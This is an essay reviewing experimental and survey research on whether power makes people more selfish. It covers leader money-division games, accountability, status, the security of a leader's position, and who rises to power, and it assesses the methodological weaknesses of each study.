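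Bendahan and colleagues measured testosterone in saliva and found that extra power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. The increase was still clear in the low group. Men in the study had more than five times as much testosterone as women on average, so "low" here means a level typical of women, and few women came near the "high" level. The researchers adjusted for sex and found no sign that the pattern differed between men and women, but they did not manipulate testosterone, so something else associated with it may be responsible.

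Another team also expected testosterone to predict whom power affects most. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes the team's experiment on 206 people. The researchers told each participant that they had the best leadership score, then made only half of them boss of a group task. The team concluded that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic. Both halves had heard the same praise, so praise can't explain the difference between them, though it could in the 2003 blackjack experiment.

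### A bigger temptation or a worse person?

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of a leader's satisfaction, *U*:

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting payment, *x* is how far the leader goes in taking more, and *l* is the gain from each step. The norm *n* is the largest *x* that other people consider acceptable. Each step beyond the norm also has a psychological cost *c*, which depends on the leader's power *p*. A leader will go past the norm only if *l* is greater than *c*. The researchers assume that *c* falls as power rises, so gaining power can lead someone who used to stop at the norm to go past it.

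In this model, a leader who refuses the selfish option will also refuse the very selfish one, unless power has lowered *c*. Each further step brings the same gain and the same guilt. But guilt may not grow in proportion to the amount taken. Suppose that breaking the norm at all feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. That leader will turn down an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, without having changed.

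Having more followers also made the selfish choice easier to justify. To gain 50 points, a leader had to take 60 from one follower, but only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that politicians who raid public funds also do little harm to each citizen. Still, a leader might take more from three people simply because each loses less.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the one-decision game with the same points, this time for euros, and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table compares the percentages who chose either selfish option in the two experiments. The percentages in the first column are the model's estimates, and those in the second come from simple counts.

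| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39 | 24 |
| Three followers, three options | 61 | 26 |
| One follower, four options | 59 | 53 |
| Three followers, four options | 78 | 47 |

The fourth option again made selfish choices much more common, but the extra followers did not. Overall, 36 percent of Giurge's leaders with three followers chose selfishly, compared with 39 percent of those with one. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −19 to 13 percentage points, which excludes a 20-point increase like the one in the Swiss experiment.

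Giurge and colleagues found that 25 percent of leaders took the milder selfish option when the fourth, more selfish option was unavailable. When it was available, 29 percent took the milder option and another 22 percent took the more selfish one. The simplest explanation is that the bigger prize tempted people who would have refused the smaller one. However, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back the leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

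### Moral reasoning

After learning their role and before dividing the money, the leaders in Giurge's study considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Their scores measured how often they chose principles such as justice and the common good over self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules. Leaders with three followers scored about 6 points lower than leaders with one. The average score was 39 and the standard deviation was about 13, so *d* is a little under 0.5.

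This looks more like a change in the person than the choices about money do, because everyone faced the same dilemmas and had nothing to gain from their answers. But it is a single result, and leaders with three followers may also have tended to be in larger sessions.

Giurge and colleagues report "suggestive evidence" that having more followers leads to selfish behavior by weakening moral reasoning. This evidence deserves little weight. Leaders with more followers did not behave more selfishly overall, so there was no effect to explain. The researchers' selfishness scale also scores the default as 1 and the generous option, an equal split of the money, as 2, so the equal split counts as the more selfish choice.

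### What a few dollars cannot show

The two experiments provide good evidence that people with a bigger opportunity to enrich themselves often take it, even when they have said a leader shouldn't. They provide much less evidence that power makes people greedier when the opportunity stays the same. Bendahan and colleagues suggest testing this by keeping a leader's dealings with one follower fixed while adding followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, a bigger opportunity could not be the reason.

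Whether power changes people or just gives them more opportunity to act badly matters for deciding what to do. Removing the opportunity should solve the problem if opportunity is the cause, but some of the damage may remain if years in charge have changed the person. For many other practical purposes, the distinction matters little. Having more people under one's control and more ways to profit from them is much of what power is, and a citizen robbed by an official suffers the same loss even if the official was always corruptible.

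The games also leave out much of what real leaders face. The leaders risked no punishment or loss of reputation, and they never had to talk to the people whose pay they cut. Larger sums would increase the temptation but might also increase the guilt, so we can't tell from a gain of $8.40 how people would treat a gain of $8 million. A game that lasts less than a day can't show whether people get used to taking more. The rules allowed every option, so the leaders who took the most were selfish but not dishonest.

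### Stricter with others than with oneself

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky tested for actual cheating in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010). In their first experiment, 61 Dutch students wrote about having or lacking power. Half of them then rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a cubicle and reported a number from 0 to 99, which decided how many tickets they got in a lottery for prizes of up to €100. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average about 50. The students who had written about having power reported higher numbers than those who had written about lacking it.

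The other half of the students rated how wrong it is to overstate travel expenses. Those who had recalled having power were stricter, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Lammers and colleagues concluded that power makes people judge dishonesty more strictly while acting less honestly themselves. But each of the four groups had only about 15 students, and two honest groups of that size would differ by more than 10 points about a third of the time because of chance in the dice rolls.

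In three further experiments, 172 students judged minor offenses, such as speeding to reach an appointment or keeping a stolen bike that the thief had abandoned. Some judged how acceptable the act would be if they did it themselves, and others judged how acceptable it would be if someone else did it. On a nine-point scale, students in the high-power group rated the acceptability of keeping the bike at 4.4 for themselves and 2.9 for another person. Students in the low-power group were stricter with themselves, giving ratings of 3.2 for themselves and 4.7 for another person. None of the experiments had a neutral group, so part of the contrast may come from powerless people being hard on themselves. In a final experiment, high-power students were also harder on themselves when they recalled power they had not deserved.

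Except for the dice task, these experiments measured opinions about imaginary situations, and most of them used priming. Stapel also fabricated data in other studies, which is another reason for caution. Bendahan's experiment is better evidence of hypocrisy, because its leaders broke their own standards with real money at stake. However, the leaders with less power often did so too.

### Ten days at work

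In *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018) studied power in real workplaces. They surveyed 108 managers from an executive MBA course three times a day for ten working days. On five of the days, the managers did tasks meant to make them feel powerful, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Mean Bosses Make Themselves Miserable, Too* describes as word fragments and the usual writing task. On the other five, they did neutral versions of the same tasks.

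On the afternoons of power days, the managers reported more yelling, swearing and rudeness toward colleagues and subordinates, and more rudeness from others. Foulk's *Being the boss is not always good* proposes that feeling powerful makes managers expect others to try harder to please them, so ordinary behavior starts to look rude. The managers also felt less relaxed on those evenings. Agreeable managers, who value getting along with others, were less affected.

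The design compares each manager with the same manager on other days, so selection effects can't explain the difference. The managers also had subordinates they could actually mistreat.

However, the only evidence of mistreatment is what the managers said about themselves. Thinking about authority earlier in the day may have made them more likely to remember a sharp remark they had made, or more willing to admit it. Reports from their subordinates would have helped to check this. The study also relied on the same kinds of priming that have failed to make people feel more powerful in other research. And since the managers held the same jobs on all ten days, the results concern the effects of thinking about power while already in a powerful job, not the effects of becoming a manager.

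### When power goes with generosity

Other studies have linked power to better behavior. People often help others to look good, so Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, looked for kindness that does nothing for a person's reputation. In several studies with 824 participants in total, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to help someone or prevent harm even if it hurt their own reputation. In one study, they were also more likely to do so than people in low-power roles.

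Hadar and colleagues then had 150 people play an anonymous dictator game. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had more status gave less. Blader and Chen found the opposite for fair treatment. One possible reason is that an anonymous gift doesn't earn respect the way visible fairness does. But the researchers measured felt power here rather than assigning it, so generous people may simply feel more in control of their lives.

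The roles are stronger evidence, and they fit the idea that power frees people from worrying about what others think. A manager who doesn't fear disapproval can defend an unpopular employee as easily as bully one. However, the main comparison was between power and status, so it shows that power encourages this kind of help more than status does, but not that power makes people kinder than they would otherwise be.

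The effect of power may also depend on status. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* found that people who had power without respect helped others less than people who had both. Status made no such difference among people without power. The second of the paper's two studies, with 142 participants, manipulated power and status separately, so the result does not rest only on self-reports.

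Cai and Yang (2025), in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality*, suggest that power may make people more helpful by making them more grateful. In a survey of 193 people, those who felt more powerful also felt more grateful and were more inclined to help, whether or not they were returning a favor. In an experiment with 199 people, those with power felt more grateful than those without it, and people who felt more grateful were more willing to return favors. Sabey and colleagues' meta-analysis also linked power to gratitude.

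Cai and Yang's experiment compared having power with lacking it, so it may show that powerlessness makes people less grateful. Returning favors is also not always a virtue in someone with power. For example, a minister may give contracts to the businesspeople who paid for his campaign because he is sincerely grateful to them.

Wanting power, as distinct from having it, can also go with generosity. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people 20 minutes of either a documentary about China or *The Experiment*, a drama about a mock prison chosen to arouse a desire for power. The participants then divided money between themselves and a girl in need. The drama made people more generous, but its effect depended on whether the experimenter was there to record the gift or the participants sealed it in an envelope.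 People who want power have an obvious reason to look generous in front of others.

These studies are no more decisive than the ones that found bad behavior, and several have the same weaknesses. But along with the meta-analyses, which found average effects on helping near zero, they make it hard to argue that power generally makes people less kind. There is stronger evidence that power makes people take more when they have a larger opportunity to do so.

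### Why wealth is a poor stand-in for power

In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In the best-known part of the research, they watched road junctions in California and found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Many people have taken this as evidence that power corrupts, and Bendahan and colleagues cite it as one reason to expect leaders with more power to behave worse.

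But wealth gives a person power only when others depend on that wealth. A retired dentist with large savings may control nobody, while a poorly paid prison guard controls dozens of people every day. Class also includes education and respect, and respect is closer to status than to power. In the traffic studies, drivers of expensive cars had no authority over the pedestrians.

The findings about class are also unsettled. Attempts to replicate the 2012 research have had mixed results. *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung, Smeets and colleagues, 2023) reports two replications, both of the field studies only. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (2022) describes an experiment in which people of higher socioeconomic status gave more than others in a dictator game played for money, but less when they could instead give time by working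 on a tedious task. Giving $10 is a smaller sacrifice for a richer person, so the first result doesn't necessarily mean that richer people care more.

The largest analysis suggests that people of higher social class are very slightly more generous or cooperative. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that Junhui Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. The correlation between social class and this behavior was 0.065, which means that in about 52 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, the one of higher class would be the more generous.

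The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behavior but only 0.016 when they could not. It was also higher for help that required giving time or money (0.079) than for intentions to help (0.039). Richer people can more easily afford to help and may care more about being seen to do so. Neither is evidence of how they would treat people under their control.

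## What makes power-holders behave better or worse?

Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis linked power to more selfishness in most settings but to less in some. A condition or trait that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect is a *moderator*. Psychologists have proposed moderators that include traits of the person, such as how much they care about being moral, and features of the position, such as whether its holder can lose it.

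### Does power bring out what is already there?

If power releases existing traits, it should make considerate people more considerate and selfish people more selfish. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh tested this in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001). They compared communal people, who try to meet others' needs without keeping count, with exchange-minded people, who expect a favor of similar value in return. They predicted that communal people would associate power with responsibility and exchange-minded people would associate it with their own interests.

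In one of the three studies, students sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then divided tasks between themselves and another student. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, while exchange-minded students left more to the other student. Few people would guess that the experiment was about the chair, so a demand effect is less likely than with the usual writing task. But the other subtle primes discussed earlier have sometimes failed to make participants feel powerful.

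In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues studied *moral identity*, or how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. They asked 102 undergraduates to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student then took up to 10 points from a shared pool, with a chance of winning $100 at stake, much as in the 2003 experiment by Galinsky et al. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had recalled having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. The comparison with the ordinary-day group suggests that power led students with a weak moral identity to take more and those with a strong one to take less.

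Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) created differences in how people thought about cheating instead of measuring existing ones. In two experiments, which Lamprinakos describes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), participants listed either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, then recalled having or lacking power. In the first, students said whether they intended to cheat on their partner. In the second, online workers could earn up to $4 by reporting how many problems they had solved, and could exaggerate. In both experiments, participants who recalled having power cheated more, or intended to, than those who recalled lacking it if they had listed positive thoughts about cheating, and less if they had listed negative ones.

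Lamprinakos and colleagues argue that power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking. If so, an official's honesty may depend on what comes to mind when offered a bribe, as well as on character. Neither experiment had a neutral group, though, so recalling powerlessness may instead have made people doubt their thoughts.

*Leader Self-Concept and Self-Interested Behavior* reports a laboratory experiment and a survey in organizations. In both, the link between leaders' power and their self-serving behavior depended on how they saw themselves.

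These results agree with one another, but most of the experiments used priming. Bendahan's experiment, which used real power, did not support the release account, because honest and dishonest leaders changed by about the same amount.

### Why moderators are hard to establish

An experiment needs many more people to show that an effect *differs* between groups than to show that it exists. Suppose an experimenter randomly makes 100 people bosses and 100 people subordinates, and half of each group are selfish by temperament. Power has an effect of *d* = 0.40 on the selfish people and none on the others. Each effect is estimated from 50 bosses and 50 subordinates, so its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.20. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28. To be statistically significant, the measured difference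 would have to be at least 0.55, which is larger than the true difference of 0.40. The experiment would therefore detect the difference only about 3 times in 10, and would overestimate it each time.

Researchers can also find moderators that don't exist. If a team measures ten unrelated traits, none of which matters, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to matter at the usual significance threshold. Moderators found in small samples therefore need replication even more than average effects do. A second experiment in the same paper helps, but less than a preregistered replication by another team.

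### Power without respect

*The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) proposes that people resent having a job that others look down on, and that power lets them act on that resentment. The researchers told 213 undergraduates that they would work with another student in a virtual consulting firm. They made some students "idea producers" and told them that other students admired the role. They made the rest "workers", who checked for typos, and told them that other students looked down on workers.

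Every participant chose tasks that the other student had to complete to enter a draw for $50. The other student could retaliate by removing the participant's name from the draw in the low-power condition, but not in the high-power condition. The list contained five tasks that an earlier group had rated as demeaning, such as barking like a dog three times or saying "I am filthy" five times, and five milder ones, such as telling a joke.

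Participants with power but no status chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for those with both (*d* of about 0.4, with an interval from just above 0 to about 0.8). Among participants with little power, status made no significant difference. Participants with both power and status were no more demeaning than those with little power, so having power was not enough to make people crueler.

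The experiment was about the size of the imaginary one above, and the difference between the effects of status was only just significant (*p* = 0.03). One of the five "demeaning" tasks was counting backwards from 500 in sevens, which is tedious but hardly humiliating. Students who had just heard that everyone looked down on typo-checkers may also have guessed that they were expected to act bitter.

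*Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* found the same pattern for helping in two studies, which offers some further support. These are not direct replications, because withholding help is different from humiliating someone. Their samples, 78 and 142, were also even smaller.

Fast and colleagues suggest that a lack of status may help explain why American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and why the guards in the Stanford prison experiment behaved as they did. The Stanford guards had been coached to be tough, so their behavior doesn't need that explanation. At Abu Ghraib, orders, fear, a lack of supervision and many other things could also have mattered, and an experiment on assigning demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, can't show how much each contributed.

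In the Kellogg School's *Power corrupts, especially when it lacks status*, Galinsky and Fast suggest making people in jobs with power but little status feel valued and giving them a chance of promotion. The experiment tested neither remedy. Showing respect takes little effort and is worth trying anyway. Promotion could have a drawback, because bosses may also lose rank in a hierarchy where clerks can rise.

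### Power over others and control over one's own life

A senior post usually brings influence over other people and more freedom to run one's own life. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) argue that these have opposite effects. They surveyed 793 people in Poland, 445 employees in the United States and 557 employees at different levels of Polish organizations. In each survey, people rated their power over others and their control over their own lives. They also reported how verbally aggressive they were, how willing they were to exploit others, or both.

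Power and control over one's own life tended to go together, so the researchers estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. In the first survey, people with more power reported more aggression than others with equal control (standardized coefficient 0.28), and people with more control reported less aggression than others with equal power (−0.20). The same pattern appeared in the second survey for exploiting others, although the result for control fell just short of statistical significance. It also appeared in the third survey for aggression and exploitation combined.

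The third survey also recorded people's actual positions. These are the averages, with power and control on six-point scales:

| What people reported | Assistants and line employees | Low and middle managers | Higher and top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others | 2.65 | 4.38 | 5.33 |
| Control over own life | 4.11 | 4.58 | 5.02 |
| Verbal aggression | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.10 |
| Willingness to exploit others | 3.01 | 3.10 | 3.17 |

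Cislak and colleagues found that top managers had twice as much power as line employees but were barely more aggressive or exploitative, and none of the differences in aggression and exploitation between job levels was significant. In their model, this is because two larger effects partly cancel out. Compared with line employees, top managers' power over others raised their antisocial tendency scores by 0.42, while their control over their own lives lowered the scores by 0.27.

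This could explain some of the conflicting evidence on power. Cislak and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Anderson, John and Keltner in which people with a strong general sense of power were no more exploitative than others. A general sense of power probably mixes both kinds of control, which would hide the harm done by one of them.

The three surveys agree reasonably well, and they are much larger than most experiments in this field. But participants reported everything about themselves at one time. Someone who enjoys arguing may come to feel influential, and someone whose life is going badly may feel out of control and also snap at people. In the first survey, control over one's own life was almost unrelated to aggression (*r* = 0.01) until the researchers held power constant, so its benefit depends heavily on the statistical model. An experiment that gave some people authority over others,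 and different people freedom over their own work, would be a much better test.

### Having to justify decisions

Accountability means having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Participants in Fast and colleagues' low-power condition were accountable in a simple way, because a partner who disliked the tasks could remove the participant from the draw. Having low status did not lead these participants to treat their partners worse. So the experiment is also some evidence that the prospect of punishment restrains people who might otherwise be cruel, although it doesn't show that they stopped wanting to be.

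Diana Rus notes in *The Dark Side of Leadership* that leaders often control scarce resources their groups need, and that some use them to enrich themselves. In 2012 Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse reported that accountability reduced self-serving behavior among powerful leaders. It had less effect on leaders with little power, who presumably had other reasons to be careful.

Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau (2013) studied *moral hazard*, in which one person makes a decision and someone else is harmed if it goes wrong. For example, a fund manager might earn a bonus on profits but lose nothing when investments fail. They found that power made people more likely to serve themselves in such situations, and that having to justify *how* they made their decisions reduced this effect. Accountability for results alone may work less well, because a reckless investment sometimes makes a profit,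 and nobody then asks why the manager chose it.

The two papers used different situations and reached similar conclusions, which is more reassuring than one team repeating its own method. The conclusion is also easier to believe than most in this area because it doesn't depend on a subtle change in how people think. Almost any account of human behavior predicts that people will take less if they expect to be caught and punished. How much less depends on who is watching, what they can see and what they can do about it, so laboratory experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a company or a government.

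### Power as a trust, a prize or a duty

People with power can see it as something they earned or as something others entrusted to them. *Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies* (Gobel, Choi and Uchida, 2025) compared these views in three studies with 926 participants in total. Power-holders who saw their power as entrusted were more inclined to take other people's perspectives, empathise with them and act altruistically than those who saw it as earned.

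The three studies used several methods, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. But the finding is recent, and the studies compared two groups of power-holders, so they don't show whether either group is kinder than people without power. If the difference holds up, organizations could remind managers whom they work for without taking away any of their power, although the managers who most need the reminder may be especially unwilling to accept it.

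The evidence is mixed on whether people behave better when their power is *legitimate*, meaning that they came by it fairly. The published cookie experiment suggests that people behave worse when their power is unexplained, while the hypocrisy experiments by Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky suggest that they behave worse when it is deserved, perhaps because deserved power makes them feel entitled.

Both findings could be true, since eating an extra cookie and excusing one's own speeding are different behaviors. But neither experiment is strong enough to establish whether legitimacy matters or in which direction.

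Tost argues that psychologists have overlooked the possibility that power also makes people feel responsible. A manager who realizes that five people's livelihoods depend on her may listen to them more carefully. Tost thinks the usual research methods hide this effect. A task that only brings the idea of power to mind gives people nobody to feel responsible for, and it will produce bold behavior because people associate the idea of power with acting boldly.

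Tost and Johnson tested the argument in experiments that gave people structural power over subordinates. They reported in 2019 that this power could make people feel more responsible for their subordinates and more considerate towards them. Overbeck and Park's attentive "professors" also fit the argument. Kipnis's supervisors, who gave workers lower ratings when they had power over them, fit it less well.

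One difference is that Kipnis's supervisors had to get more work out of their subordinates. A boss whose job is to raise output may feel responsible to the company but not for the staff. A sense of responsibility is a promising explanation for why some power-holders behave better than others, but its effect probably depends on whom they feel responsible for.

### When leaders can lose their position

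The most extensive set of experiments on how the position itself affects behavior concerns *security*, meaning whether power-holders expect to keep their power. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which leaders had to choose between protecting their own position and helping their group. In most cases the leaders did what was best for the group.

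In the experiments described in *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), participants first filled in a questionnaire about what they wanted from high rank. People high in *dominance motivation* agreed with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going." People high in *prestige motivation* wanted respect and admiration. The experimenters then put each participant in one of three conditions. Stable leaders directed a task, evaluated the other members and decided their pay, and knew that the roles were fixed. Unstable leaders had the same powers but heard that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In the third condition, all the members were equals.

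In one experiment, the experimenter mentioned that one member of the group was especially good at the task. Leaders who were high in dominance motivation and whose position was unstable tended to give that person the job of timing the others with a stopwatch, which made no use of the skill. In another experiment, such leaders sent a skilled person away and kept someone they had heard was inept. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to a problem to themselves. Leaders whose position was stable did none of this, however much they wanted dominance, and neither did leaders who mainly wanted prestige.

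Maner and Mead also found that the selfish behavior disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. A leader who wants to beat a rival needs skilled people, so the leader's interests are closer to the group's. The experiment measured how leaders treated their own group, so it doesn't show that competition makes them behave better in general.

Mead and Maner, in *On keeping your enemies close*, found that dominance-motivated leaders also wanted to stay physically near a skilled subordinate. In one experiment, they placed their chair about 5 inches from the subordinate's when their position was unstable, compared with about 25 inches when the two were equals. The more they worried about being outperformed, the closer they sat. In later experiments by Case and Maner, leaders whose position was unstable limited how many messages a skilled subordinate could exchange with the others,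 and paired that person with someone they were unlikely to get on with.

These experiments used real roles instead of priming, measured what leaders chose to do, and replicated one another, but Maner's research group ran all of them. Maner and Case describe ten in detail, all of which found the predicted pattern. Even if each experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all ten would succeed only about 11 percent of the time, which is a reason to wonder whether some failures went unpublished. The pattern is also especially hard to detect because it requires a particular motive and a particular condition together. An independent, preregistered replication with a large sample would be more informative than an eleventh success from the same group.

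### Does security make power-holders better or worse?

Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. Approach-inhibition theory seems to predict the opposite, that people are least inhibited when their power is most secure.

The two accounts agree that insecure leaders pay more attention to threats. They disagree about what leaders do next. In approach-inhibition theory, a threat makes people hold back. In Maner and Mead's experiments, it made some leaders act against the person who posed it. An insecure manager might do both, by being scrupulously honest about expenses and also quietly blocking a talented deputy's promotion. So the disagreement depends on the kind of conduct:

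| Kind of conduct | What approach-inhibition theory predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or careless acts, such as taking too large a share | More when power is secure | Maner and Mead's experiments did not test this |
| Acts against possible rivals, such as sidelining a skilled subordinate | More when power is secure, if they count as disinhibited | More when power is insecure, but only among leaders who want dominance |
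| Aggression towards subordinates | More when power is secure | More among power-holders who feel incompetent |

There is no conflict over greed, because the experiments gave stable leaders little chance to be greedy. They measured only misconduct that helps a leader keep a position, so it is unsurprising that stable leaders, who could not lose theirs, didn't sideline their best workers. Those leaders might still have taken more than their share of money if the experiments had involved dividing it. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that unstable power gives some leaders a motive to harm their own group, but not the broad claim that it corrupts more than stable power.

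The evidence on how power-holders treat rivals does conflict with approach-inhibition theory, but the conflict could be a matter of definition. A worried leader who assigns a skilled person to keep time is making a calculated move, not failing to suppress an impulse. Defenders of the theory can reasonably say that it was never about such behavior. But then it leaves out much of what people fear from rulers, since purges and the silencing of critics are also ways of dealing with threats.

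The sharpest conflict is over aggression, which the theory treats as a typical result of feeling free to act. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Fast and Chen (2009) reported four studies in which people with power became aggressive if they felt incompetent in the area where they held it. This aggression came from feeling threatened rather than safe. Fast and Chen measured power in workplaces in two studies, used a writing task in one and assigned roles in the other. Boosting people's sense of their own worth removed the aggression in both studies that tried it.

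The same result appeared with several methods, so it doesn't depend on priming alone. But all four studies came from one team and were done before preregistration was common. Feeling incompetent also differs from having an insecure job, since a judge with lifetime tenure can feel out of her depth. If feeling incompetent is what makes bosses aggressive, giving them permanent positions would not stop the aggression.

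Evidence on risk-taking also counts against a simple version of approach-inhibition theory. In 2011 Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky reported that people with unstable power took more risks than people with stable power, apparently because instability was stressful. The theory would have predicted that unstable power makes people more cautious.

An experiment could test the two accounts against each other by randomly giving leaders stable or unstable power, then giving all of them the chance to take extra money from the group and to remove a member who might replace them. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that stable leaders would take more money, while Maner and Mead's account predicts that unstable leaders would remove more rivals. If both predictions held, making leaders more secure would lead them to remove fewer rivals but take more money.

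## Does power change people, or do worse people gain it?

The experiments on secure and insecure leaders assigned power at random. Outside the laboratory, people compete for power, and the winners may already differ from everyone else. In *The Power Paradox* (2016), Dacher Keltner, who helped develop approach-inhibition theory, argues that people gain power by serving others and then lose the habits that won it. If he is right, a survey comparing managers with their staff might find no difference even though power had made the managers worse, because they started out kinder than average.

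### Why would groups give power to generous people?

*A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) explains why groups might reward generosity. Weaker members can ally against a bully, however strong. They also gossip, so someone who treats people badly soon gets a reputation for it. Intimidation is therefore a poor way to gain power, and influence tends to go to people who advance others' interests.

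Part of their evidence comes from chimpanzees and bonobos, whose high-ranking members keep their position partly by settling disputes. The rest comes mostly from groups of young people. At a summer camp in the 1970s, the more outgoing children became leaders. Among 48 members of a college fraternity, peers saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether those teasers were new or established members. In a 2001 study of a fraternity and a sorority, extraverts gained influence as the hierarchies formed.

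However, extraversion means being sociable, energetic and assertive, and selfish people can be all three. In addition, the 2001 study measured power by asking peers about influence, prominence and respect, which are closer to status than to control over anyone's pay. Fraternity members have to win over their peers to get ahead, whereas a company manager who charms the directors can rise while treating the staff badly.

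A group that chooses its own leader may not choose a generous one. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which players elected representatives to decide how much to contribute to a common good. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those the players voted out. Selfish players gave 71 percent of their votes to selfish candidates, and fair players gave 79 percent of theirs to fair ones. The result shows that serving one's own group can be quite different from being a decent person. It doesn't refute Keltner's claim that groups reward people who serve them, because a stingy representative may serve the voters well by leaving other groups to contribute.

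According to KQED's *UC Berkeley's Dacher Keltner on 'How We Gain and Lose Influence'*, Keltner believes that leaders become less empathetic, generous and open-minded the longer they hold power. This is the other half of the paradox, and it describes change over years, whereas most of the experiments behind it lasted less than an hour. Several of the best-known experiments also failed to replicate, and the cookie study remains unpublished.

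### Fourteen years after college

To find out who gains power, researchers need to measure people's character before they have power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in two preregistered studies of 457 and 214 people, reported in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. The participants filled in personality questionnaires as undergraduate or business students in the United States. About 14 years later, they reported their rank, influence and control over subordinates. In the smaller study, 540 coworkers also rated the participants.

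Extraverts had gained more power in both studies (standardized coefficients of 0.25 and 0.24). People who were disagreeable as students (quarrelsome, cold and selfish) had gained about as much power as agreeable people (0.05 and 0.02). This was true of men and women, in large and small organizations, and in both combative and friendlier company cultures.

The coworkers' ratings suggest why. People who intimidated others tended to have more power (*r* = 0.21), but so did people who were generous and helpful (*r* = 0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous and helpful, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The coworkers rated behavior and power at the same time, though, so some people may have been helpful because they already had the power to help. The participants also chose which coworkers to nominate as raters.

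The result contradicts the idea that nasty people have an advantage in gaining power, but it also fits poorly with Keltner's view, since agreeable people had no advantage either. Anderson and colleagues point out that organizations failed to screen out people who do great harm when in charge.

The researchers also measured personality again at the end of the study, years later. If power had made participants more disagreeable, those with the most power should have been more disagreeable by then, but they were not. This result counts against the idea that power steadily erodes a person's character. Power may still cause the bad behavior people notice in bosses, as the researchers suggest, because people may not notice such a change in themselves or may be harsh only with subordinates.

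The evidence supports Keltner's account of how people gain power better than his account of what power does to them, but it supports only a modest version. Outgoing people are more likely to gain power, and people who behave helpfully tend to have more influence, but a kind personality is no advantage.

These studies have limits as evidence about rulers. The participants had attended selective universities and were on average in their late thirties, so few can have reached the top of a large organization. About a third of the people contacted for the larger study took part. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he thought disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep their allies. The confidence intervals for disagreeableness also reach 0.14 and 0.15, so disagreeable people could still have a small advantage.

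### Few chosen from many

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé studied psychopathic tendencies and leadership in a 2019 meta-analysis, which covered 92 independent samples, according to Medical Brief. The researchers use the term for a combination of boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy, which people can have to any degree. In a summary for SPSP, Landay and Harms report that people with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders, and that their employees strongly disliked them. When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, the advantage in becoming a leader appeared among men.

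This is compatible with Anderson's result. Boldness probably helps people become leaders, and it is part of psychopathy but not of disagreeableness. A bold person who cares about others might become a leader just as easily.

A slight tendency for worse people to gain power matters more when a few people are chosen from many. Suppose a harmful trait has a correlation of *r* with whatever gets people selected, and both follow bell curves. The average level of the trait among those selected is then *r* × *i* standard deviations above the population average, where *i* is how many standard deviations their average selection score is above the population's. The value of *i* is about 1.8 if one person in 10 gets a post and about 4.0 if one in 10,000 does.

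The effect is greater at the extremes. Consider the 2 percent of the population with the most of the trait. This is the percentage of post-holders who would come from that group:

| People competing for each post | If *r* = 0.10 | If *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 9.9 |

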